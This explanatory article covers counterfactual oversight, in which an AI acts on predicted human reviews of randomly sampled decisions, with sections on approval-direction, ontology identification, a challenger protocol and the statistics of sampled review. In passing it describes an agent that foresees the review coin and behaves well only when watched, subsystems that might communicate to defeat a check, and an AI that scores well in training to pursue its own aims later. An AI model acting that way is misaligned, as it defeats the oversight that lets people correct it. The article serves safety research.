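# Counterfactual oversight: guiding an AI by randomly sampled human reviews

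## What problem are sampled human reviews meant to solve?

Counterfactual oversight is a proposed way to supervise an AI system that makes far more decisions than people could check. For each decision, the system predicts what a human reviewer would say about it and acts on that prediction. Occasionally, a human reviews a randomly chosen decision, and the system learns from the review. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), described this approach in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. A related design, the counterfactual oracle, is a question-answering system that earns a reward for accuracy only in the rare episodes when nobody reads its answer.

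Counterfactual oversight is meant to address the difficulty of specifying what an AI should do. "Do what your overseer would approve of" is a short and attractive instruction, where the overseer is the human or group of humans whose judgment should guide the AI. It is much harder to define, in terms a machine can use, who the overseer is and what "would" covers.

### Approval in place of a goal

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits the instruction to a series of 2014 blog posts in which Christiano suggested designing AI systems to maximize approval for their actions instead of trying to reach some goal. The main essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a human called Hugh and an artificial agent called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give every available option "if he considered it at length", then takes the option with the highest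 expected rating. An agent that chooses this way is approval-directed, and the rating it estimates is Hugh's hypothetical approval, meaning the rating he would give if asked, whether or not anyone asks him.

Most people writing about AI safety at the time assumed that a powerful machine would pursue a goal, and looked for ways to make the goal agreeable. Christiano worried that a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake, because it would lose the goal if people corrected it. He expected mistakes in an approval-directed agent to do less damage. Suppose Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates proposals after a glance. Arthur, the agent, then behaves sloppily, and people notice and fix the problem, unless Hugh approved of concealing it. The designers also have to decide less in advance. In a situation nobody foresaw, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of,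 which can include changing its own design.

According to the essay on Arbital, the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by Arthur's ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower. In chess, for example, an approval-directed Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think good, even if better ones exist. Nearly all of Christiano's reasons for wanting such an assistant anyway depend on the ratings being hypothetical. Since Hugh does not actually rate anything, he can oversee many agents at once. He can hypothetically spend longer on a single decision than anyone could in practice, with powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can even rate small internal choices, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore, though there may be billions of these each second. The overseer who makes Arthur capable is therefore an idealized Hugh, judging as he would with more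 thought, information or help than he really has.

The same trade-off appears in a more recent training method, *MONA* (2025). It is a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in which foresight comes from an overseer's approval of single actions. The method is safest, but restricts the agent most, when the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the whole plan run in the real environment and bases approval on the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning and loses the safety benefit.

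### What V leaves undefined

About a year after the first essay Christiano restated the proposal, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, as a function for an agent to maximize. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = how good an action the human operator would consider a to be, upon reflection.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* describes a goal-directed counterpart, U(w), which is how good a person would judge a possible world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. Both functions are examples of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means describing what is good by describing how to find out. Evaluating U requires judging entire futures, which may last billions of years and be as foreign to us as our world would be to the first farmers. V only requires judging one action, and Christiano argues that this takes no more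 knowledge than the AI has. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a prize. Hugh needs to work out which box is the better bet on the AI's evidence, and to think about it at least as long as the AI can, but he does not need to find out where the prize is.

Even this modest sort of reflection needs to be specified, as an example in the earlier Arbital essay shows. Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. It puts the chance of a collapse at 1% and assumes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across at a risk that no sensible person would accept. Christiano proposes that Hugh rate risky behavior badly even when it turns out well, and that the ratings reflect the stakes. For instance, a needless detour could earn 0.995,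 a necessary detour 1 and a fatal crossing 0. The detour then has an expected rating slightly above 0.995, and Arthur stays off the bridge. "Hugh, upon reflection" therefore does not yet specify a single judge, because Arthur can make opposite choices depending on whether Hugh is assumed to know more than Arthur or to share its ignorance.

Christiano acknowledged from the start that a formal definition of V would require formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". He thought that defining the operator amounts to understanding how learning works, especially language learning, and he connected this task with what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, called ontology identification. Defining reflection means starting from a physical system that computes, such as a brain, and inferring what it would do if it made no mistakes. He added that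 a goal-directed design would face both tasks too. That is fair, since U also contains a person and an idealized process, but it shows only that V has no special disadvantage here. In the essay on Arbital, he preferred to let supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, determine what both terms mean.

### How a machine could lose track of a diamond

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to model the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding whatever in an AI's model corresponds to something that humans care about or refer to. The usual example, from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond is a useful test case because it can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the problem can't be solved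 even for diamond, there is little hope of solving it for human values.

One way to fail is to have an unknown substrate, meaning that the designers do not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Designers who know about atoms but not nuclei might build an AI that considers only universes of classical atoms. In its model, a carbon atom is a token with the number 6 and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The AI measures diamond by counting the 6s that have four 6s on their lists. Then it sees the results of quantum experiments. None of the universes it can consider contains quantum fields, so the simplest hypothesis left is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating a quantum world and feeding the result to the AI's webcam. The AI now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe that contains the computer. A sensible agent would have concluded that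 carbon atoms are the ones whose nuclei have six protons, and carried on as before. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and adds that no one had proposed even a candidate formula for it.

The other way to fail, an unknown representation, can happen even when there is no gap in physics. Designers may know exactly what a diamond is but not how the AI's model represents one. The extreme case is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input. The designers can read such a program's output, which predicts the next bits from the webcam. The program may contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds in the room from the program's code. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't solve this, because it can take control of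 the webcam and show itself pictures. This difficulty is probably more pressing for practical systems than gaps in physics. A realistic AI would model an airplane wing as a wing and hardly ever as atoms, and further learning may change its most efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers any new physics.

Translating between two models can be easy for someone who can read both. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The human owner's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's model has a variable for what is at each point in space. A short loop over the points converts the AI's description into the owner's, but only someone who already knows what the AI's variables stand for could write it. Christiano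 and colleagues treat ontology identification as a crucial sub-problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when a translation exists. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Each hidden variable must make X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known, a condition called mediation. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines its value and so does X₂ alone. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be a function of each. The standard example is the temperature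 of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and once it is known, distant chunks carry no further information about each other.

The theorem still holds when its conditions are slightly off, and it fits the evidence that concepts often converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that infants learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to contain representations of many human concepts. They also stress that a variable of the required kind does not always exist. Even if we know that Alice's variable is some function of Bob's, we still may not know which function.

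### From a diamond to Hugh after long thought

A similar problem arises if we replace "diamond" with "Hugh, after long thought". The first ambiguity is about substrate, since "Hugh" could mean a certain body or a certain pattern of reasoning that the body happens to carry out. Both descriptions pick out the same man today, but could stop doing so as the AI's science or Hugh's circumstances change. Arbital raises the same point about an AI that consults its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. The AI needs a definition of "programmer" to do this, and if the definition mentions carbon atoms, an AI whose model now contains only quantum fields may be unable to identify anyone to consult.

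Finding Hugh in the AI's model is no easier. An AI could predict his office's email traffic very well without having any single variable for him. Its model might spread him across turns of phrase, working hours and account names, or merge him with the assistant who drafts his replies. Designers who want to maximize V would have to find the part of the model that corresponds to Hugh judging an action. Like the designers of AIXI, they can read the predictions but not the model behind them.

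Borderline cases also come up. An AI that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. That decision matters little, but it matters a good deal whether Hugh with ten assistants, a powerful computer and a year to think still counts as Hugh or has become a committee. According to Arbital, redrawing a value-laden category decides a question of value. The boundary of "Hugh, upon reflection" is a clear example.

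Identifying Hugh is a harder version of identifying diamonds, but his long thought adds a new problem because it never happens. Diamonds exist, and one method that Arbital considers is to identify them as the causes of labelled pictures of diamonds. There is no picture of the conclusion Hugh would have reached if he had spent a week on a question he never heard of. The AI must construct that event by taking whatever represents Hugh in its model, changing his circumstances and working out what follows. The choice of changes matters because, as Christiano worried in the essay on Arbital, very long thought might alter the thinker, who could come to care less about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions. That is closer to life and easier to predict, though the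 AI would also have to identify the human concept of "completely normal conditions".

Wentworth and Lorell's conditions suggest why the missing event might matter in principle. Hugh leaves traces in his letters, his voice and his friends' memories, and any one of these may be enough to identify him, which is roughly what redundancy requires. A judgment he never forms leaves no traces of its own, so an AI can only infer it from the judgments he did form. For redundancy to hold, separate bodies of evidence about Hugh would each have to lead to the same answer. They probably would for easy questions, but this is much less clear for questions that really need a week of thought.

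A commenter on Arbital's diamond article thinks the whole problem is an artifact of the toy example. The commenter argues that no one would hand-code the meaning of "programmer" in terms of atoms. An AI would learn the meaning from its perceptions, and could relearn it the same way after its theory of physics changed. This reply is persuasive about Hugh himself, whom the AI can keep observing through any change of theory, but less persuasive about Hugh after long thought, whom the AI has never observed.

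### Three ways of defining approval

How much of this burden falls on the designers depends on what kind of input the AI can accept. In his Arbital essay, Christiano supposed that a black box does the hard work of prediction, and he considered three versions of it.

The most convenient box understands natural language and can attach a probability to any sentence. For each available action, the designers ask it what rating between 0 and 1 Hugh would give if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. The agent takes the action with the highest expected rating. Replacing Hugh with a wiser overseer only requires editing the question. This is easy because the box already has the whole concept of the overseer, including which man "Hugh" refers to, what it is for him to understand a situation, and how to reason about hours of thought that he does not spend. Christiano describes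 natural language as the case in which people share all their concepts with the machine, so whoever built the box has already solved ontology identification.

The box at the opposite end can attach probabilities only to perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". It shares only the most primitive concepts with its designers, so they must define the overseer entirely in mathematics. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had already attempted something similar. He proposed placing an emulation of a human brain in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopting whatever values it eventually settled on. The emulation corresponds to the operator, and its run in the environment corresponds to the reflection. Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not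 obviously end in disaster, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The proposal does not assume that the AI already has any concept of the overseer, but it requires the designers to provide a complete emulation of a person. The AI's task is also less precise than the definition, because an AI that could not run such a long computation would presumably have to reason about its result from what it knew of real people, and that knowledge is stored in the AI's own ontology.

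Christiano expected real systems to fall between these extremes, where people and machines share some concepts, but imperfectly.

The remaining box can only learn from labelled examples. Given pairs of inputs and outputs, it guesses the output for a new input. Arthur keeps a statistical model of two series, its observations and its approval ratings. At each time step T, it takes the action a with the highest predicted approval, written approval_T(a), and then records what it observes. Hugh may rate any action at any time step, including steps long past and actions that Arthur did not take. A sufficiently clever Arthur would work out that approval_T(a) refers to whatever rating Hugh will eventually enter. Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with the other two and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

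Labelled examples require the fewest assumptions. The designers do not need to describe Hugh in English or in mathematics, because the system uses only the numbers he provides. "Upon reflection" then means only after as much thought as Hugh actually gives, so if the designers want his verdict after several hours' thought, he must spend those hours thinking. In the essay on Arbital, one of Christiano's three worries about the whole approach was whether examples alone can define an approval-directed agent, or whether the agent needs a shared vocabulary with its programmers. He was "cautiously optimistic" about the examples.

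Counterfactual oversight is a version of learning from examples in which chance decides when Hugh has to answer. On Arbital, Christiano gives a modest reason for actually consulting him, which is that it provides "a concrete experiment for the predictor to predict". The predictor is the part of the system that estimates what a review would say. Christiano adds that a predictor that could handle bolder hypotheticals might not need a human at all, because it could estimate what someone called Bob would say if he had trained as an overseer. But the AI would then have to find Bob in its model, imagine him with training he never had, and work out his opinion, which involves all the presuppositions of the natural-language case.

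The proposal therefore rests on the difference between two quantities. V(a) is the judgment of an idealized overseer, which in general is never actually made. R(a) is the rating that a real review of action a would produce if a were randomly selected for review. For a few actions, the review happens and the AI learns the rating. For all the others, it predicts R(a) and acts on the prediction. If it predicts R(a) accurately, does it do what the designers wanted from V(a), even though no one has specified which part of its model represents the operator, upon reflection? Or must the AI still locate an idealized overseer in its own model, even when some reviews really happen?

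## How does an agent follow reviews that almost never take place?

An agent can only learn to predict R(a), the rating that a review of action a would produce, if some reviews happen. Christiano's essay on Arbital explains how to arrange this by comparison with three familiar ways of running a machine that trades assets, operates heavy machinery or fights a war. A fully autonomous system runs without human supervision. A system with a human in the loop does what a person tells it to do. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth arrangement, with a human in the counterfactual loop. The system uses its prediction of what the person would answer to guide every decision, but it rarely asks the person.

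Human time is expensive and people answer slowly, so a system with a human in the loop can only work at human speed. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, describe the speed advantage a system can have over more closely supervised competitors, which has already appeared to a limited extent in high-frequency trading. A fully autonomous system is fast, but its designers must write down everything they want. Christiano's example is a trading program that buys any asset it expects to cost more tomorrow. The asset might be frozen, or the purchase might be unethical, illegal or politically awkward. The counterfactual loop is supposed to avoid such trades without losing speed, by having the program also predict what a person would object to.

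*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) traces many criticisms of "levels of autonomy" to the assumption that there is a single loop, with people either inside or outside it. The first three arrangements share that assumption, but the counterfactual loop consists of two loops. The machine decides in seconds, while reviews that may take hours gradually correct how it decides. One criticism, that people lose track of the situation, still applies because a reviewer who sees one decision in 100,000 has to reconstruct its background from scratch.

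### One decision under the coin

Suppose Hugh oversees a purchasing agent that makes 100,000 decisions a month for a chain of hospitals. One of them is whether to order surgical gloves from the usual supplier or from a new one that charges 15% less.

The agent first uses a random number generator to flip a biased coin that comes up heads with review probability ε. Christiano's illustrative value is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. If the coin comes up heads, the agent sends Hugh the two offers with the relevant context, and Hugh rates them. He can take days, even if the gloves have arrived by then. On tails, Hugh hears nothing. Either way, the predictor estimates the rating that Hugh would eventually give each option if the coin came up heads, and the agent acts on the estimate. If the predictor's data include news reports of forced labor at the new supplier's factory, for example, it might predict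 that Hugh would give the cheap order 0.2 and the usual order 0.8. The agent would then buy from the usual supplier.

Hugh's review therefore does not decide the order being reviewed. If the coin had come up heads, Hugh might have rated the cheap order 0.9, because he knew that inspectors had since cleared the factory. The agent would still have bought the expensive gloves, and could have used what it learned from his rating only in later orders.

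An advantage of this delay is that nobody is waiting for the answer, so Hugh can spend hours on a choice that the agent made in a second. This should reduce his own mistakes. A group could also take his place. Christiano's extreme case is a "democracy-in-the-loop", in which a whole electorate gives the feedback, though he acknowledges a few practical issues.

### Why the agent must not foresee the coin

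Hugh reviews almost none of the orders, so predicting his rating of an unreviewed order depends on what else would have been different if he had looked. If he had looked at the glove order because someone had complained about it, for example, he would probably have rated it more harshly. The coin removes this ambiguity because only chance would have led him to look.

It also makes the prediction an ordinary one. When the predictor does its work, it does not know how the coin landed, so heads is still possible. All it needs to estimate is

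E[r | x, a, heads],

which is the expected rating r given the situation x, the action a and the fact that the coin came up heads. Christiano observes that any useful predicting system must be able to make conditional predictions of this kind. The predictor can also learn from cases in which the condition held, namely the orders Hugh really reviewed, and only chance separates them from the others.

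All of this fails if the agent can predict the coin flip. The conditional probability of a rating given heads is the probability of both together divided by the probability of heads, so it is undefined if the predictor is certain of tails. If the predictor has worked out how the random number generator behaves and is almost sure that the glove order will get tails, heads would be evidence that something odd had happened, such as tampering with the generator. The predictor would then be estimating how Hugh rates gloves in a world where someone has tampered with it. An agent that could predict heads could also choose to behave well only when Hugh was going to look.

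In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano has the cases for review chosen after the system has made its decision, so there is no result yet for it to discover. The system could still try to predict the random number generator's output. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a cryptographically secure generator, but he finds it reassuring that extreme cases have a nearly perfect safeguard that takes fairly few resources.

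### Why the review probability is not zero

Hugh's reviews are useful even if the predictions are good. They give the predictor an experiment to predict, and, as Christiano describes in the essay on Arbital, they also supply training data and keep the overseer in practice.

The predictor needs fewer ratings if it can learn from other evidence. At a review probability of 0.001%, Hugh reviews one order a month on average, and in about 37% of months he reviews none. That is far too little data for a predictor that learns only from his ratings. A more sophisticated predictor that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can expect that person to object to any plan that involves dropping them, even if it has never seen a rating of a dropped box. The purchasing agent could learn in the same way from Hugh's emails and the hospitals' written policies.

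A weaker system may have to consult Hugh regularly. Christiano suggests spreading the work of reviewing by sharing data among many similar systems. If 1,000 hospital chains ran copies of the agent and pooled their reviews, each copy could learn from about 1,000 reviews a month instead of one. Pooling helps less if the chains have different standards, because one overseer's rating is then only indirect evidence of the rating another would give.

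An overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. This limits how rarely a person can do reviews, but not how rarely each machine is reviewed. One person could look after a warehouse of thousands of machines and stay in practice by carefully reviewing a few of their decisions each day or month.

### Strong and weak predictors

The benefit to the overseer depends mostly on how good the predictor is. A good enough predictor may not exist for every task, and prediction gets harder as the domain gets more complex. But Christiano points out that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, since it only has to anticipate human judgments. He concludes that adequate predictors will certainly exist by the time AI is broadly at human level. This conclusion is reasonable if the overseer works unaided, but less clear if the overseer has powerful AI assistants, because the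 predictor then has to anticipate what they will contribute to the review.

A strong predictor is seldom wrong about what people would say. Any failure of the system is then either a prediction error or something that would also have gone wrong under real human oversight. A strong predictor might even do better than a person in the loop, who has less time to think. It can also adjust when circumstances change. If a flood closed the usual glove factory, a predictor with information about the flood could predict that Hugh would now accept a supplier he normally avoids. Hugh does not need extensive training beforehand because he can learn about a decision when it reaches him, and this may cost less than paying engineers to write a correct purchasing rule.

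A weak predictor makes mistakes that a human overseer would have caught. Christiano defends such a system by arguing that it will fail from a lack of human judgment, not from having different preferences from the overseer's. The difference may be hard to see from outside, since a weak predictor that has never connected suppliers with forced labor buys the cheap gloves, just as an agent indifferent to forced labor would. The difference matters more when correcting the system, because a review that exposes the mistake improves the weak predictor, whereas an agent with different preferences might learn only what Hugh wants to see.

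Even a weak predictor can beat a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. To check this, Christiano proposes that designers record the circumstances of a set of decisions, have people deliberate about each one at length, and compare how well the AI and a person deciding on the spot predict the outcome. In the hospitals, Hugh could give a panel a week to consider 200 past orders, then see whether the agent or a hurried buyer agreed with the panel more often. Christiano thinks passing such a test would answer the most common human-rights objections to autonomous weapons, though he worries more that these weapons would make killing cheap and safe for the attacker.

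A good score on the test does not show that the system will keep cooperating. Every kind of oversight needs the machine to "go along with it", and a flexible system that aimed to exclude the human would have many opportunities to do so. Christiano considers the predictor a minor addition to the many things that can already fail, including the communication channel and the overseer's understanding of the situation. He also thinks the counterfactual loop helps because one overseer can cover detailed plans and a wider range of actions, including ones that might exclude the overseer.

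### Adding a challenger

In 2016 Christiano proposed a more elaborate procedure. *Concrete approval-directed agents* presents it as code that someone "could literally write today", although existing learning methods would not make it work very well. It uses two learning algorithms. A proposes actions, and B can challenge them. Both learn to choose outputs that earn high scores from a human operator, on the assumption that a score will follow. Each action goes through these steps:

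1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system carries it out at once and moves on.
2. In the other 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system carries it out, B scores 0 and A receives no score.
3. If B challenges the proposal, the system holds it back and asks the operator to judge both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator can start any number of assistants to help find and weigh faults in the proposal. The assistants follow the same steps, except that B has a chance to challenge everything they propose.
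5. The operator gives A +1 for a good proposal or −1 for a bad one, and gives B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system drops the proposal without acting on it and asks A for another.

B scores zero for staying silent, so it should challenge whenever it expects a positive score. If p is the probability that the operator will find a challenge appropriate, the expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. This threshold could keep B from challenging risky actions. If the operator approves only of challenges to proposals that would have ended badly, B has no reason to challenge a proposal with a 30% chance of disaster. The operator can avoid this by approving of challenges to serious risks whatever the outcome would have been, much as Hugh had to mark down a risky bridge crossing that went well.

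With the coin flip, the glove order went ahead whether or not Hugh reviewed it. In the 2016 protocol, however, the operator scores only proposals that the system has held back. The operator therefore has to judge a proposal on the arguments for and against it, without seeing its results, so A must be able to justify its choices. Christiano considers this very demanding. It seems much easier, for instance, to train a drone on how well it flies than to train it to explain why a particular motor command is appropriate. The protocol also depends on assistants to make the operator a competent judge of such explanations.

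An earlier version included a third algorithm, C, which was slightly less intelligent than A and B. The operator was supposed to filter their outputs through C before consulting them. Christiano removed C when he realized that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, in which case its limitations would prove little. He remarked that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

### How many orders Hugh reviews

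The two procedures give Hugh very different amounts of work. Of the purchasing agent's 100,000 decisions a month, about 1,000 reach B. If B challenges 40 of these, Hugh reviews 40 orders that month. Under the coin procedure, he would review one order a month if the coin came up heads 0.001% of the time, and 1,000 if it came up heads 1% of the time. At an hour each, 1,000 reviews would take about six people a month, while 40 would take one person a week.

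Hugh's assistants add to the total number of reviews, because B can challenge their proposals too. If the assistants make 10 proposals during each review and B challenges 4% of them, each review leads to 0.4 more reviews on average. The 40 original challenges then produce about 67 reviews in all. At 25 assistant proposals per review, each review would lead to one more on average, and the expected total would have no limit. In principle the operator can use any number of assistants, but in practice the operator has to use them sparingly or use ones that B seldom challenges.

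With a challenger, Hugh's average score also stops being a reliable measure of the agent's usual performance. The 1,000 proposals that reach B are chosen at random, but B selects the 40 that Hugh sees, so those 40 are not a random sample. A receives −1 thirty times and +1 ten times, for an average of −0.5. If B missed no bad proposals, 970 of the 1,000 were good, and Hugh's scores for all 1,000 would have averaged +0.94.

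A biased average need not stop A from learning, because A only has to find out which proposals score well. A more serious problem arises if B overlooks a whole type of mistake. For example, the agent might make 500 orders a month that split large purchases to stay under a spending limit, and B might never have learned to challenge them. With a 1% coin and no challenger, Hugh would see about five of these orders a month. With B as the challenger, he sees none, so A never receives a score for one. B also has little reason to improve, since it loses nothing by staying silent and would discover that Hugh objects only if it challenged a split order as an experiment.

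A challenge does not permanently block an order, either. When A proposes a replacement, the system again has a 99% chance of carrying it out unchecked. The steps do not forbid A from repeating the rejected order, and only the low score discourages it.

### From a research grant to training practice

Christiano developed counterfactual oversight in a blog on AI control, partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round. Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was recommended for $50,000. In his project summary, he identified the problems that the AI might do harm by predicting the operator wrongly and that the operator might need to oversee work too complex for an unaided person to understand.

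Kumar's (2016) profile for the institute, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano was also considering non-random reviews, in which researchers would evaluate the decisions they could learn most from. In his example, a phone interrupts its owner's call with an alert about a calendar event. The phone has never done anything similar and is unsure whether it did the right thing, so it sends a record of the decision to an evaluator, who asks the owner how the interruption felt.

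The main reason to be selective was the cost of human ratings. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explains that developers can reuse labelled images to train many models, but ratings of a system's own answers mostly help that system, and it needs new ones as its answers change. He suggests training a separate evaluator to predict the human ratings and having people rate only the most informative cases, an approach called active learning. Like the challenger, active learning gives up a plain random sample to save reviews. It works for the phone because the phone can detect when it is uncertain. A predictor that is confidently wrong would not flag its mistakes for review, but selecting cases by coin flip would eventually send one of them to a person.

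Random reviews are also close to what machine-learning engineers already do. They usually collect and label examples, train a system on them and release it. The examples may become out of date, or the system may turn out to have relied on coincidences in them. A standard remedy is to keep labelling a small share of the cases the system meets in use and training on them. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes counterfactual oversight as a strict form of this practice, in which any case may become a training example and the system cannot tell which will. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats counterfactual oversight as a counterfactual oracle applied to imitating humans.

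Christiano describes the system as trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly, whereas most engineers would say that it tries to solve some underlying problem and that the labels help. He acknowledges that the wording makes no technical difference, but it reflects a change in his views. He had expected that training with human feedback could only give a sophisticated AI useful information about goals that its designers had defined in some other way. Thinking about counterfactual oversight largely persuaded him that human feedback could be part of the definition of correct behavior, though he considered many related questions still open.

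In December 2022 Christiano gave a similar account of how to train an AI that makes plans. Developers evaluate a random set of its decisions with the help of AI assistants. The evaluations are good enough that the AI can expect a low score for any action it knows people would dislike on reflection. Training should then favor an AI that tries to act well. Christiano thought this was most likely to fail because the evaluations were not good enough, or because the AI earned high scores only to further its own aims and pursued them once conditions differed from training. The random sampling is almost the same as in his early essays, but he again uses the phrase "on reflection", which appeared in the definition of V.

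## What does random sampling guarantee?

The purchasing agent can't predict which of its orders Hugh will review. Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the reviewed decisions therefore can't differ noticeably from the others. He calls this a formal guarantee and concludes that a system that behaves well on the reviewed decisions must also behave well on the rest.

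### Why the reviews are representative

Let x_t be the situation at decision t and a_t the action the system takes. Let C_t be 1 if the coin sends the decision to Hugh and 0 if it doesn't. The coin comes after the decision and is independent of everything that led up to it, so

P(x_t, a_t | C_t = 1) = P(x_t, a_t | C_t = 0).

If 2% of all orders are split purchases, then on average 2% of the reviewed orders are too, even if nobody has thought to look for them. This holds only if chance alone decides which orders Hugh reviews. If he skips a tenth of the selected orders because their paperwork looks tedious, he no longer has a random sample, and the orders he skipped may be the ones with problems.

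Random sampling addresses both weaknesses that Christiano sees in ordinary training examples, which can become outdated or contain misleading coincidences. Random reviews continue as long as the system runs, so this month's reviews come from this month's orders. Christiano also imagines a learning algorithm that keeps track of time, so it can follow a trend or predict a change instead of treating every old rating as equally relevant. Some delay remains, because at one review a month, the agent could work under new conditions for several months before Hugh rated any order made under them.

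Random reviews also expose coincidences, or spurious correlations. Suppose the engineers took all their examples from one careful hospital, where every order from a well-known brand happened to be a good one. The system learns to trust well-known brands, and later buys a recalled product from one of them. The original examples contain no such order, but a random sample contains them about as often as they occur in use. If one order in 200 is like this, 1,000 reviews will include about five. Christiano concludes that spurious correlations are unlikely to make a human-level system that keeps learning this way behave badly in a predictable way. The conclusion is limited to predictable failures because the system can still be wrong about a pattern that no review has happened to include.

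Engineers already test systems on examples kept out of training. Those examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so a good score shows that the system handles that collection, which may differ from the data it receives in later use. A system might also recognize such a test, but it can't tell in advance which cases will be reviewed if an unpredictable coin flip selects them.

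### Estimating the average loss

A random sample can still be a lucky one, so "must behave well" is too strong without some arithmetic. Let l_t be the loss from decision t, meaning how bad Hugh would judge it to be on a scale from 0 to 1. After T decisions, the designers want to know the average loss, (1/T) Σ l_t, but they only see the losses that Hugh reviewed. They can estimate the average by adding up those losses and dividing by εT:

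estimate = Σ C_t l_t / (εT).

The coin is independent of the loss, so the expected value of C_t l_t is ε l_t. The expected value of the estimate is therefore Σ ε l_t / (εT), which equals the average loss, (1/T) Σ l_t, so the estimate is unbiased. At a review probability of 0.1%, each reviewed decision represents 1,000 decisions.

This derivation assumes only that the designers know ε and that the coin does not affect the loss. It holds even if the orders change from day to day, an opponent chooses them to cause trouble, and earlier reviews influence later decisions. It also does not depend on how, or whether, the system represents Hugh or his judgment. This is an advantage over V, the judgment of an idealized overseer, which nobody can sample. However, the estimate measures only the losses that Hugh would report, and his reports could be wrong.

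Unbiased estimates can be far off. If a share p of decisions each cause a loss of 1 and the rest cause none, the standard deviation of the estimate is about √(p/(εT)). For a million decisions (T) with p at 1%, that is about 0.3 percentage points when the review probability (ε) is 0.1%. When ε is 0.001%, it is about 3 percentage points, three times the 1% that the designers are trying to measure.

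If a share p of all decisions is bad, the chance that Hugh sees no bad decision in n randomly sampled reviews is (1 − p)^n. If he sees none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. A million decisions at ε = 0.1% give about 1,000 reviews, and solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.3%. Up to about 3,000 bad decisions would therefore be consistent with Hugh seeing none. At ε = 0.001% there are about 10 reviews, and the bound is about 26%.

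| Review probability | Expected reviews in a million decisions | 95% upper bound on the bad share if all reviews are clean | Bad decisions at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 26% | 260,000 |

These figures assume that Hugh recognizes every bad decision he reviews. If he overlooks half of them, the bound for 1,000 clean reviews doubles to about 0.6%. Running the system longer does not reduce the number of bad decisions that could go unseen. The chance that B bad decisions all escape review is (1 − ε)^B. At ε = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% when B is about 3,000, whether the system has made a million decisions or a billion.

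At Christiano's illustrative review rate of 0.001%, a system that makes a million decisions would get about 10 reviews, which provide very little statistical assurance about its behavior. A predictor that also learns from other evidence may well behave properly after 10 reviews, but the reviews alone would not show that it does.

### A disaster that the coin misses

Averages are also the wrong measure if one decision can do enormous harm. Suppose the purchasing agent places a single order for a contaminated drug for every hospital in the chain. The order escapes review with probability 1 − ε, which is 99.9% if the review probability ε is 0.1%. Even if the order were reviewed, the review would probably come too late to prevent the harm.

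Allowing larger losses does not fix the estimate. Say the contaminated order has a loss of one million and the other 999,999 orders have none, so the average loss is 1. The estimate then has a 99.9% chance of being 0 and a 0.1% chance of being 1,000. Its expected value is still exactly 1, as the derivation requires, but no designer could learn anything useful from it in time. The problem is worse for actions that end the reviews themselves.

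The 2016 protocol would help only if the order were among the 1% of proposals that reach the challenger and the challenger recognized the danger.

### When averages are enough

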